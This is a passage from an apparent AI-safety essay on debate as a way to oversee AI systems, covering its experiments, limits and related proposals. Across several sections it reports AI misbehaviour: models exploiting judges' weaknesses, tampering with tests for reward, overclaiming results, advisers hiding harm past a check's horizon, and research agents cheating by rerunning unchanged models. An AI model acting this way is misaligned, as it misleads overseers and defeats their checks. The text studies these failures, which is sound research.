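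Alice could still learn because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem. For example, if the judge accepts 10 per cent of her correct solutions and 2 per cent of her wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher reward on average. But a judge that rejects nearly everything is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the single-player baseline prompts. They compared debates of two and four turns, but always limited each piece of generated text to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the researchers had to restrict its reasoning. Some of Alice's improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within the limit.

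### A prover-estimator game that barely learned

Only one of these experiments trained models on a game with recursive subclaims. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used a version of prover-estimator debate, with multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Stronger models decided the leaves, the subclaims that were not broken down further, by majority vote.

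Bob trained after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch. Bob's score depended on the squared difference between his probability for each subclaim and the truth, which rewarded accurate estimates. Alice earned rewards for finding subclaims he had misjudged and for reaching the right answer. Over 100 training rounds, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

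Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the models can learn in training. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. This made the verdicts on the leaves noisy, so Bob couldn't learn good probabilities and Alice could learn little from her rewards about how to improve. The paper's abstract says that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator. But Alice behaved almost the same as the starting model, which suggests that she didn't learn to exploit anything.

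The theory assumes that Alice has a stable argument and that Bob responds well to her strategy. Neither condition held here, so the experiment can't refute the theorem, but it does show that suitable rewards alone aren't enough to make small models learn the game. Guan and Hou also saved computation by keeping the trees shallow and the splits small, which excluded the settings where obfuscated arguments would arise. They didn't vary those limits or measure obfuscation.

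### The problem with using an answer key

Apart from Kenton and colleagues' word limits, the main restriction the experiments varied was the number of turns. None of them compared stable with unstable arguments, changed the permitted depth of a decomposition, or tested a full trace with an opponent. The effect of the theory's restrictions therefore remains unmeasured.

To find out whether a restriction excludes true conclusions, researchers need to know which conclusions are true, usually because a program can test the answer or compare it with a key. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several datasets because the answer keys contained too many errors. Choosing tasks this way makes the scores meaningful, but it favours short, self-contained problems on which a flaw is relatively easy to demonstrate. Good results on these problems provide little evidence about long arguments whose flaws nobody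 can find.

However, a known answer doesn't always come with an argument that the judge can check. A researcher can multiply two large primes, keep them secret, and ask debaters about the factors of the product. A researcher could also plant a single flaw in a large program without telling either debater where it is, and could score the debate even though neither side could easily find the flaw. Guan and Hou recommend tests with hidden flaws, but only after training works reliably on simpler tasks.

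Debate experiments can also cover science, but they still need questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, while consultancy produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

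These debaters weren't specifically trained to win, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words in every debate. Carro and colleagues didn't vary those limits, so the effect of the limits is unknown. The result with human judges is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would cope with a debater trained to exploit them.

### Whether honesty carries over

The main reply to the selection problem is that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check may stay honest on those they can't, so debate needn't settle every question directly. In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, one participant argued that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect honesty to generalise usefully in this way. On this view, debate training only has to make that generalisation more reliable, for example when a researcher asks a model which experiment to run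 next.

Some evidence suggests that honesty can spread beyond the questions used in training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit when their previous answer was wrong, which also made them more honest in other settings. One test used questions that a model always got wrong, usually with the same false answer. Most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared when the admissions followed the answer key and contradicted what the model apparently believed, but much of it returned when they followed the model's mistaken belief instead.

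This favours training on questions where the model knows the right answer, as it often does on checkable tasks. It is less encouraging for debates that Alice can lose even when she is honest. If she believes a true claim but has no argument for it that satisfies the restrictions, training penalises her for saying what she believes. The same could happen when Bob persuades the judge to reject a correct solution.

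Brown-Cohen and Kenton also argue that debate could prevent harm on other tasks by catching misbehaviour during training. A coding model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests, for example, may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate training overrode an instruction telling Alice to give wrong answers, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. But they tested her on the same kind of mathematics problem, so the result doesn't show that honesty carried over to another subject.

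When Kenton and colleagues repeated some of the same research's training with a fifth of the data, Alice's ability to win the judge's approval extended to new problems more readily than her mathematical ability did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while each mathematics problem requires its own skills. A model could therefore learn to please the judge on checkable tasks and use the same tricks on tasks that are harder to check.

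Strong performance also doesn't guarantee honest reporting. In *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates models on real requests for scientific work, reviewers found overclaiming in 6.4 to 68.2 per cent of assessments, depending on the model. The rate didn't follow overall quality. Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model had nearly the same quality score, but their overclaiming rates were 32.6 and 9.7 per cent. This is evidence against the assumption that honesty comes with general ability. It isn't evidence against debate training, because the comparison can't show which training methods caused the difference.

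A direct test would be to train two models on checkable tasks, one with debate and one without, and then compare their honesty on a different kind of question. For questions without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge that is kept out of training. The stronger judge might catch tricks that fool the weaker one, but a model that has learned to exploit a weakness the judges share would appear honest to both.

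## Empirical questions answered from patterns in data

Many questions about the world pass these restrictions because they can be answered by applying a stated procedure to sources that others can consult. In the 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle represents human judgement and any other outside information, such as search results, camera images, sensor readings and the output of other programs. If Bob disputes a measurement, the judge queries the instrument or database just as it would ask a person for an opinion.

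Suppose Alice claims that a river's average temperature in July was above 20 degrees. A gauge took 744 readings, one every hour. Alice copies them out, adds them up one at a time and divides the total by 744. If her answer is wrong, she has misreported a reading or made an arithmetic mistake, and Bob can find the error by repeating her work. The judge then looks up one reading or checks one step of the arithmetic. The review of caffeine studies works the same way, except that some of its steps need human opinions.

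A debate like this assumes the readings are correct. If the gauge reads one degree too high and the true average was 19.5, Alice can follow the procedure perfectly and win with a false conclusion. Bob can object only if the procedure requires her to test the gauge, for instance against a second thermometer. The judge must also be able to repeat the query later, which is possible with the gauge's log but not with a walker's glimpse of dead fish, unless the walker took a photograph.

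An analysis can also mislead without containing a false step. Li and colleagues mention an AI agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and chooses the most surprising one to analyse. If an agent tests 200 subgroups with no real effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten will look significant by chance. Alice could write a flawless trace for any of those ten. Bob has something to attack only if the procedure requires Alice to report every test she ran and the judge has access to a log of her work.

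### Knowledge that comes from many examples

Some empirical knowledge comes from generalising from data rather than from a procedure that anyone could write down. Barnes and Christiano contrast this with step-by-step reasoning, and they give two reasons why experts can rarely spell out all they know for a layperson. Experts have concepts that make their arguments short, and they often trust those concepts because the concepts have worked before, without being able to derive them from anything simpler. A layperson can learn a concept's definition from an argument, but can't gain the experience that makes the expert trust it.

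In her interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a mechanics problem that a physicist could solve either by using conservation of energy or by adding up the forces. The physicist may have a strong sense that adding up the forces will get messy, but no reason to give except having solved many similar problems. If an opponent answers that adding up the forces has usually worked better, the judge has two conflicting reports of experience and no step to check. Barnes could sometimes tell when an argument about mechanics looked suspicious, but said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

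Similar difficulties arise in other fields:

- A radiologist says that a shadow on a scan is probably cancer. She can point to its ragged edge and cite studies of how often ragged edges mean cancer. But if she is relying on an overall look that she learned from 50,000 scans, there may be no study of that look, and she may have no name for it.
- An agronomist forecasts a poor harvest. A debate can check how often dry springs led to poor harvests in the past. It has more trouble with the weight the agronomist gives to dozens of small signs this year.
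- An AI system learns a language from text in that language alone, with no dictionary or parallel translations, and says that a certain word means "debt". Its evidence is the way the word behaves across thousands of passages, none of which the judge can read.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raised the translation case as one of the worst for debate, but wondered whether a debater could sustain a lie about it. If the word means "tax" and Alice claims it means "debt", Bob can look for passages where "debt" makes no sense, and Alice has to explain each of them without contradicting herself. A false claim about the factors of a large number can't be tested this way, because the claims about different intervals are largely independent. The suggestion is plausible, but a judge who can't read the language still has to rely on the debaters for the meaning of every other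 word in those passages.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same limitation in a wider group of methods that use AI systems to help people supervise AI. Most of these methods rely on the system to explain or argue for what it does, but its behaviour may come from statistical correlations in a large dataset, or from concepts it learned from experience that have no short description in ordinary language.

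Training might reduce the problem. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may forget their reasons because remembering them hasn't been very useful. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so a model trained this way might keep more of its reasons in a form it can state. This could help when a model would otherwise lose its reasons, but it would help less when the judgement was never based on anything shorter than the data itself.

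### When people cannot answer the individual steps

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models learned knowledge by adding a second oracle to the theory. The human-judgement oracle now answers each query with yes, no or "don't know". The second oracle represents what the debaters have learned. It gives the same answer whenever the human-judgement oracle answers yes or no, and it also answers some queries on which people would say "don't know", which might include whether a scan shows cancer. The paper assumes that a program can replace any single query to the second oracle with a longer series of steps that people can judge.

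In this model, the debaters can again try to save work by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If Alice's argument has n steps and each expands into n steps that a human can judge, they deal with about 2n steps instead of the n² in a full trace. The saving grows with more levels of expertise, where each level expands into queries at the level below. With d levels of n steps each, the debate needs about d × n steps instead of n^d. For example, three levels of 1,000 steps would require about 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

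Learned knowledge does not by itself make the shortcut fail. The shortcut works if the second oracle can answer every query in the short version. Bob has the same learned knowledge as Alice, so if she lies about one of the answers, he can tell which one. She then has to defend the lie in steps that people can judge, and he can check those steps too.

It fails when the second oracle's answer is "don't know" and Alice writes yes or no anyway. In the worst case, exactly one of her n guesses is wrong, and Bob has to expand all of them, which takes n² steps.

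Bob could truthfully say that Alice doesn't know the answers she has written down. But the judge can't consult the second oracle, and when Alice expands one of her guesses, it will almost always be right.

Breaking even one judgement down into arguments a human can check may take too long. If a system learned to read scans from a million examples, the only support a human could check for one of its judgements might be those examples. Reviewing them at a minute per scan would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The debaters would also need the examples, which an efficient learner doesn't keep.

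Under a form of the extended Church–Turing thesis, people could follow any AI computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Even a polynomial slowdown could make an argument too long for people to follow in practice. If the polynomial were n¹⁰⁰, an argument that takes the AI system ten steps would take people 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

A neural network's classification of a scan is easy to translate into a long series of multiplications and additions, and a person could check any one of them. A trace of this arithmetic would prove that the network classified the scan as cancer, but not that the patient has cancer. That depends on whether the numbers the network acquired from its training data capture something true about scans, so the judge would still need a reason to trust what the network learned.

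### Testing the skill behind an answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob test Alice on questions he has made up. For this he needs a trapdoor, meaning a question he can create together with a secret that lets him answer it. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate must also be unable to tell the made-up questions from the real ones. Whether Bob can do this depends on details of the problem. A cryptographic hash function h scrambles its input so that nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from an output. Suppose the task is to find, for a given x, a w that makes h(x, w) a string of zeros. Bob can't create an example with a known solution, because finding even one suitable pair is hard. If each question can instead have its own target y, he can pick x and w at random, calculate y = h(x, w), and keep w secret. A commenter pointed out that Alice could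 also say she doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against her only if the made-up questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that the team didn't know how to express this condition in a useful form.

Empirical fields often have plenty of questions with known answers. A hospital may have 500 old scans for which a biopsy later settled the diagnosis. Bob can show them to a copy of Alice that never trained on them. If she is right on 90 per cent, her accuracy on scans of this kind is probably within three percentage points of that figure. The debaters then have to settle how often the system has been right about such shadows, which they can do by a stated procedure, rather than explain why a shadow looks like cancer.

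The test is less useful for comparing two rules that are almost equally good. If one approach to physics problems succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 91 per cent, a researcher must try each on about 13,500 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. An expert may have learned many differences this small. A success rate is also an average, so it is little help in predicting the outcome for an unusual patient.

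Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but the scoring must not reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which the honest probability of an event is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. They therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater expects the best score by stating its true probability. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the overconfident one about −0.18, where zero is perfect. Scoring against outcomes can train forecasters without any argument, but someone who has to act on a forecast today can't wait for the result.

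*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving one debater more computing power than the other for questions such as "what is the best design?" Alice may present the best answer she has found so far while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win by doing that work, and the judge can see whether the result depends on who had more resources. A moderate increase in computing power does not help a debater find the factors of a large number, and it may not help with a pattern that a system could only have learned from data neither debater still has.

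### Choosing rules that people find plausible

Testing a system on old scans assumes that new ones are similar. If every test scan came from one hospital, the system may have learned to recognise that hospital's equipment, and its test results won't apply to a different clinic. Christiano's 2020 proposal, "learning the prior", aims to let people control this kind of generalisation. A prior is what a learner treats as plausible before it sees the data, and nobody chose a neural network's prior for being sensible.

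Barnes described a simplified version of the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). In her example, workers who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs. They have a set D of correctly labelled photographs, in which every husky is on snow, and an unlabelled set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network trained on D might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". That rule and "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fit D equally well, but a person will find the second rule far more believable.

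The method searches for a set of written instructions z that gets the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over every photograph x and label y in D.

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photograph x if the instructions are correct. People can't rate every combination, so models learn to imitate their ratings. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to label the rest in the same way. The models only imitate people on the kind of material they were trained on, so the generalisation from dogs on snow to dogs on grass comes from people following the instructions.

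The human prior matters most when rules fit the data about equally well, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose people consider the wolf rule 100 times as plausible as the snow rule, but some photographs show huskies that are curled up or partly hidden. For each of these photographs, a person using the wolf rule gives the right label 80 per cent probability, while the snow rule gives it 99 per cent. After 22 such photographs, the snow rule has the higher score. To reverse this, people have to improve the instructions, perhaps by describing a curled-up husky, or give the snow rule a much lower prior.

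Barnes worried about a more serious version of this problem with ordinary training. She told Filan that a network might learn to reason about how its training works and how to get a high score, instead of learning an honest model of the world. Any mistakes in the training data favour the first kind of network, because it can reproduce them, while an honest model would be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. *Imitative Generalisation* describes a related failure, in which a model gives the answers that people would give even when it knows better ones, and so would look honest on every question that people can check.

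In a debate, z would serve as a reference work. The developers would go through the training data once and record what it supports, so debaters would not have to argue about the data whenever someone relies on experience. A physicist's sense that energy is usually simpler than forces would become a line in z, which a debater could cite and a judge could accept as a leaf. For any serious subject, z would be far too long for a person to read, so Barnes suggests using debate, or a similar method, to help people work with it and judge how plausible it is. This brings back part of the original difficulty, because showing that a huge collection of rules is plausible may itself take a long argument, and a few bad rules could be as hard to find as a few wrong steps in a proof.

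### Whether people could understand the result

The main obstacle is finding a form for z that can hold everything a neural network could learn, that a computer can search efficiently, and that people can understand. Text is easy to read but hard to search, because there is no simple way to calculate which small change of wording would improve the score. Barnes's post suggests that people could propose and revise instructions while a model learns to imitate how they explore. The more serious problem is that language may not convey some knowledge efficiently. People recognise dogs without instructions, so a few words and a diagram might be enough for that task, but it is much less clear what instructions would let a person predict how a protein folds.

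Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. If z were only text, this person would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. With an annotated network, they could conclude that a photograph shows a husky because the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active, without knowing how each detector works.

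The notes have to be accurate, and success on the labelled photographs doesn't guarantee this. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, the network still gives the right answer for every photograph in D. A person could catch the mistake by seeing that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and not to ears or coat. But they would need to understand the network's structure well enough to notice that something is missing. Microscope AI requires the same understanding. In that proposal, researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use the knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of vision networks respond to, learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. This is encouraging, though dogs are easy for people to study by eye.

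Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". When Filan asked her about it in 2021, she said some impractical versions would do roughly the right thing, but no version seemed likely to work.

### What researchers have tried since

Later work has mostly examined parts of the idea or pursued the same goal in other ways. A 2022 post, *notes on learning the prior*, explains the original construction and problems that Irving had raised with it. Its writer treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment. According to a comment on the post, safety would still require either that the difference between what people can see and what the model sees be small enough to fit within the available safety margins, or that researchers find a way to make the model act only on the knowledge that people can read.

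A small working system resembles the proposal. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a learner that represents hypotheses in ordinary language and translates each one into a Python program to calculate how well it fits the examples. Its prior is fitted to human judgements, so hypotheses that people find plausible should get a higher prior probability. The system was designed for human-like learning from a few examples, not for supervising AI systems. It shows that fitting a prior over sentences to human judgements is feasible on a small scale. It doesn't test whether people can use a body of rules drawn from far more data than they could read, which debate would require.

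OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how to get a strong model to perform well beyond what a weak supervisor can judge, rather than trying to supervise every question. Methods such as debate usually require that a problem can be split into parts, or that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This approach needs no argument for an individual diagnosis or translation, but people have to trust the model's own way of generalising, which learning the prior was supposed to avoid.

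A third approach is to try to read the knowledge out of the model. In eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano and others set out in 2021, a person questions a "reporter" with access to what the model knows. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an idealised version, in which a mathematical translation turns the model's internal concepts into ones the person understands. If the person can use that translation, their feedback unambiguously shows what they value. The difficulty with the radiologist's nameless pattern is finding such a translation.

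Researchers have also trained probes, small classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Some probes need labelled examples and others don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists both kinds, along with imitative generalisation, among the methods for cases where better human oversight may not be enough. It cites the original posts by Christiano and Barnes from 2020 and 2021 for imitative generalisation. A reliable probe could show the judge whether Alice believes her diagnosis or is filling in an answer she doesn't know. The judge would still need her record on past scans to decide how much to trust that belief.

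## Strategic questions that depend on how others respond

Old scans can test a diagnosis because a tumour doesn't react to the radiologist. Competitors, negotiators and attackers do react, so a claim about a plan has to cover their replies. "Black can win this chess position" means that Black has a move such that, whatever White replies, Black has a further move, and so on until checkmate. With x for the planner's moves and y for the replies, the claim has the form

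∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … the planner wins.

This is the same alternation of "there exists" and "for all" that takes debate up to PSPACE.

### How fast a written strategy grows

To prove such a claim in writing, Alice needs a strategy that gives her next move for every reply the opponent could make. With 20 possible replies at each turn, her strategy covers 20³ = 8,000 lines of play after three exchanges and 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, after ten. Reading the ten-exchange strategy at one line per second would take about 325,000 years. The strategy includes only the moves Alice would play. If she also has 20 options at each turn, the full game has about 10²⁶ lines.

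Some winning strategies can still be described briefly. In one game, two players start with two equal piles of coins and take turns removing any number from one pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile. That rule is a witness a judge can check, however large the piles are. But if every problem in PSPACE had short, checkable witnesses, PSPACE would equal NP, which complexity theorists don't believe.

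A chess study gives an idea of what a short description of a strategy loses. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used language models to describe a chess engine's strategies. An opponent typically has about 35 possible replies, so the descriptions covered only the three best at each turn. Thirty students then played puzzles from a chess manual. Their scores estimated the chance of winning from the final position, and perfect play scored 0.722.

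When the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply, the students averaged 0.452 unaided and 0.604 with a description written by OpenAI's o3 model. In a stricter test, the researchers tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst. The students then averaged 0.437 unaided and 0.513 with the description, so its benefit halved. Solutions written by the manual's human author lost less of their benefit, though scores varied widely between students.

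General ideas helped even less. On another 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 unaided, 0.611 with a list of relevant concepts such as king safety, and 0.813 with a description based on the engine's moves. But most players can't follow the long sequences of moves that engines recommend, according to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025).

### Playing out a single line

Debaters with unlimited computing power don't have to write the strategy down. Irving and colleagues explain this with the board game Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. But the novice can ask a second copy for a countermove, ask the first copy to answer it, and continue until the game ends, and then only has to count the score. If both copies play perfectly, this one game shows whether the first move was good, because each side would have chosen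 any moves that favoured it.

When the debaters have limited computing power, the result depends partly on how well they play. Suppose Alice's first move loses, but only to a reply whose purpose becomes clear 15 moves later. If Bob can look only eight moves ahead, he may miss it and let Alice win the debate with a false claim. An honest Alice can also lose. If her first move is good but she finds the right move on each later turn only 95 per cent of the time, her chance of getting through ten more turns without a mistake is about 60 per cent.

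Bob may even be able to prove that Alice is wrong without being able to beat her. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of them always succeeds, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then win by using that strategy. So the first player has a winning strategy, but on large boards nobody knows what it is. If Alice claims that the second player can always win, Bob can refute her with this short proof, but to refute her by playing, he would need winning moves that nobody has found.

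### Why one bad reply is enough

A stability requirement would also exclude most claims that a plan works against every reply. The following derivation applies the sensitivity measure ρ, as Li and colleagues use it, to a plan with b possible replies at each turn:

1. The plan works only if it still works after each of the b replies. A single exception overturns the claim, so this split is a conjunction with ρ = b.
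2. To show that the plan still works after a particular reply, Alice names her next move. Bob can overturn this only by showing that the named move fails, so this split has ρ = 1.
3. Each exchange therefore contributes a factor of b, and d exchanges give b^d.

With 20 replies and three exchanges, the total is 8,000, equal to the number of lines in the strategy. With 35 replies, the total is 42,875. Sampling gives Bob no guaranteed advantage over picking a line at random.

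The claim becomes more stable if Alice can tolerate some bad replies. Suppose she claims only that her plan works against more than half of 20 replies, and says that it works against 18. Eight of those 18 answers would have to be false to overturn her claim, so ρ is 2.25. This weaker claim may be good enough for a shop whose customers don't know its plan, but an opponent who has seen the plan will choose one of the two replies that defeat it.

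Even the opposite claim, that a plan fails, can be unstable. If the reply that defeats the plan needs follow-up moves, Alice has to show that it succeeds whatever the planner does next, which is another conjunction. She avoids this if the planner has committed to a written rule that determines every move. She still has to find replies that defeat the plan, but she can then refute it with one list of them, and the judge can apply the rule to see where they lead.

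### Claims that no better plan exists

Recommending a plan as the best means claiming that no alternative is better. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, two turns are enough to settle that claim if the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice proposes Alaska, and if a better destination exists, Bob names it and wins. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob's suggestion has already shown that Alaska wasn't the best.

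The judge can't rank two strategic plans without working out how each would fare against other people's responses. Bob may also be unable to find the better plan, and a small change to the question can make finding it much harder. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contrasts two problems about routes through a network. If Alice wrongly claims to have the shortest route between two points, Bob can quickly compute a shorter one. If she wrongly claims to have the longest route that visits no point twice, nobody knows a fast general method for finding a longer one.

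Giving Bob more computing power than Alice helps when progress is gradual. For example, a longer search often finds a better delivery schedule. Factoring has no intermediate stage between no progress and success, so after a million failed candidates Bob still has nothing to show the judge. A commenter on the post said that a solution would have to show that gaps this wide occur only alongside extra structure that a debate could exploit.

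Strategic questions include both kinds. An attack on a well-designed cipher may achieve nothing until it succeeds completely. A plan that depends on the cipher can therefore look as safe after a year of searching for attacks as it did after a day, even if a successful attack exists.

### Laws, negotiations and security plans

A new law is a first move, and officials, companies and courts respond to it. The same post cites Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Moses gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in those laws, and the legislators who passed them didn't know how much power they were giving him. The post suggests that a debate would involve an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" in the drafting.

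Suppose one clause of a bill closes a public authority once it has repaid its debts, and another clause, 80 pages later, lets it take out new loans to repay old ones. Each clause looks routine, but together they let the authority stay open indefinitely. If Bob notices, he can name the two clauses and the judge can read them. Alice would find it much harder to show that the bill contains no trap. A bill with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, and a trap may also depend on existing laws. If the drafter knows more law than Bob does, Bob's silence is only weak evidence that the bill has no trap.

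A negotiator often doesn't know what the other side wants. Alice might claim that an opening offer of £900,000 will lead a seller to accept £950,000. Bob can play the seller, but he is rewarded for making the plan fail, so he may reject an offer that the real seller would accept. Few negotiating plans work against every reply, because the other side can usually walk away. The buyer needs to know what this seller is likely to do, and records of similar sales may be better evidence than a game against Bob.

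Security planning is closer to chess, since attackers do look for the most damaging reply. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones in four games, including wargames and debate. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in playing strength, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. The study tested debate as a separate game and didn't use it to judge plans in the wargames, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it would help with security planning.

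### Chess players with deceptive advisers

Chess is useful for testing strategic advice because researchers can later use engines to judge which moves were good. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed giving a player an AI adviser with a hidden goal, either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player would first choose a move and could then switch only to one the adviser suggested, which would let researchers measure the adviser's influence. In another version, a friendly and a hostile adviser would debate in front of the player. The paper reports no results.

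In 2023, volunteers played two informal games of what they called Deception Chess. In each, a player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose. The player and advisers discussed the moves in an online chat, and each game was limited to three hours.

The player won the first game, but at the end he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly recommended good moves in the first half to gain his trust. One of them talked him out of a poor queen move that the honest adviser had suggested. Later, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice he believed was winning, but the player found it suspicious and rejected it.

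In the second game, the player was new to chess and the gap in skill was wider. A deceiver urged him to capture a rook, which would let his opponent take his queen. The honest adviser called the capture a terrible blunder, but time was short, and the player took the rook immediately and went on to lose the game. He had also been confused about chess notation and had thought there was only one deceiver. The advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions.

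The organiser never ran more than these two games, which differed in players, advisers and opponents, so they can't show how often deception succeeds. The first does show that a player can win without knowing whom to trust. Before the games, a volunteer pointed out that a player with enough time could ask two advisers who disagreed to play out the position. The organiser wanted to prevent this, because people can't try out a real plan in another world first. If players could do this, the experiment would mostly test how well the advisers played, not whether the player could judge their explanations.

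### Plans that can still be checked

Debaters can settle claims about the next few moves. With 20 replies at each turn, two exchanges produce 400 lines, which a judge could check in under seven hours at a minute each. If Alice considers only three replies at each turn, ten exchanges produce 59,049 lines, which she could write out for Bob to search. Her claim then covers only those replies, and only for ten exchanges. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile adviser to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, and such an adviser could use a fixed limit to work out how long the harm has to stay hidden.

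The debaters can also agree on a list of threats. Suppose a company wants to know whether its plan would withstand a competitor's price cut, the loss of a supplier and 13 other specific events. Alice claims the plan would withstand all 15, which is few enough for the judge to check each one if the arguments are short. If Bob thinks of another threat, he can propose adding it. If Alice wins, the debate shows that the plan can handle the listed threats, but not that the list is complete.

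Simulations can test more situations than a judge could examine by hand. If Bob disputes a result, the judge can rerun the simulation, just as it would look up a disputed gauge reading. If a plan succeeds in all 300 independent random runs, Alice can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than about 1 per cent of such runs.

Random runs can greatly understate what an opponent can achieve by choosing when to act. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, let a very strong chess engine make one or more moves for a much weaker one. The weaker engine averaged 0.515 points per game without help, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With one strong move, it averaged 0.512 if the moment was random and 0.705 if the moment was well chosen. Even five strong moves at random moments raised the average only to 0.585. Keren measured only help, but timing could matter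 just as much for sabotage.

A simulation can instead search for damaging replies, as Cui and colleagues did in their stricter test. Trying three replies at each of ten turns and continuing only from the most damaging one requires 30 trial replies, whereas trying every combination would require 59,049 complete sequences. The result is an upper limit on the plan's worst-case performance, because an untried reply could be more damaging.

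## Questions of research judgement

A research project raises nearly every kind of question discussed so far, from whether a program runs to which study should come next. Li and colleagues imagine a social-science agent with fairly open-ended instructions, so it has to make many decisions with several plausible options and respect requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose a ministry gives such an agent the records of 400 schools and asks whether free breakfasts improve attendance. Alice defends the finished paper and Bob looks for flaws. The table lists six questions they might dispute.

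| Question | What could settle it | What a debate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Running it | Nothing, since a computer can check |
| Is the change in attendance calculated correctly? | Repeating the calculation | A full trace, so that Bob can name a wrong step |
| Did the agent choose its analysis after seeing the results? | A record of everything it ran, and when | A log that the agent can't edit |
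| Would attendance have followed the same trend in all the schools without breakfasts? | Earlier studies and data from earlier years | A combining rule that everyone accepts, and a stable argument |
| Does the result matter? | Opinions about its size, novelty and use | A rule for weighing those opinions |
| What should the agent study next? | Carrying out the alternatives | Results that don't exist yet |

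The third question depends on good records. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system that keeps them. Its AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of other models. For each experiment, an agent writes a short paper describing its method. The system freezes the text before any results exist, and another model compares it with the code. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score through random variation. An agent could do the same in the breakfast study by repeating a random step until the result looked significant. If the log is complete, Bob can point to the repeated runs.

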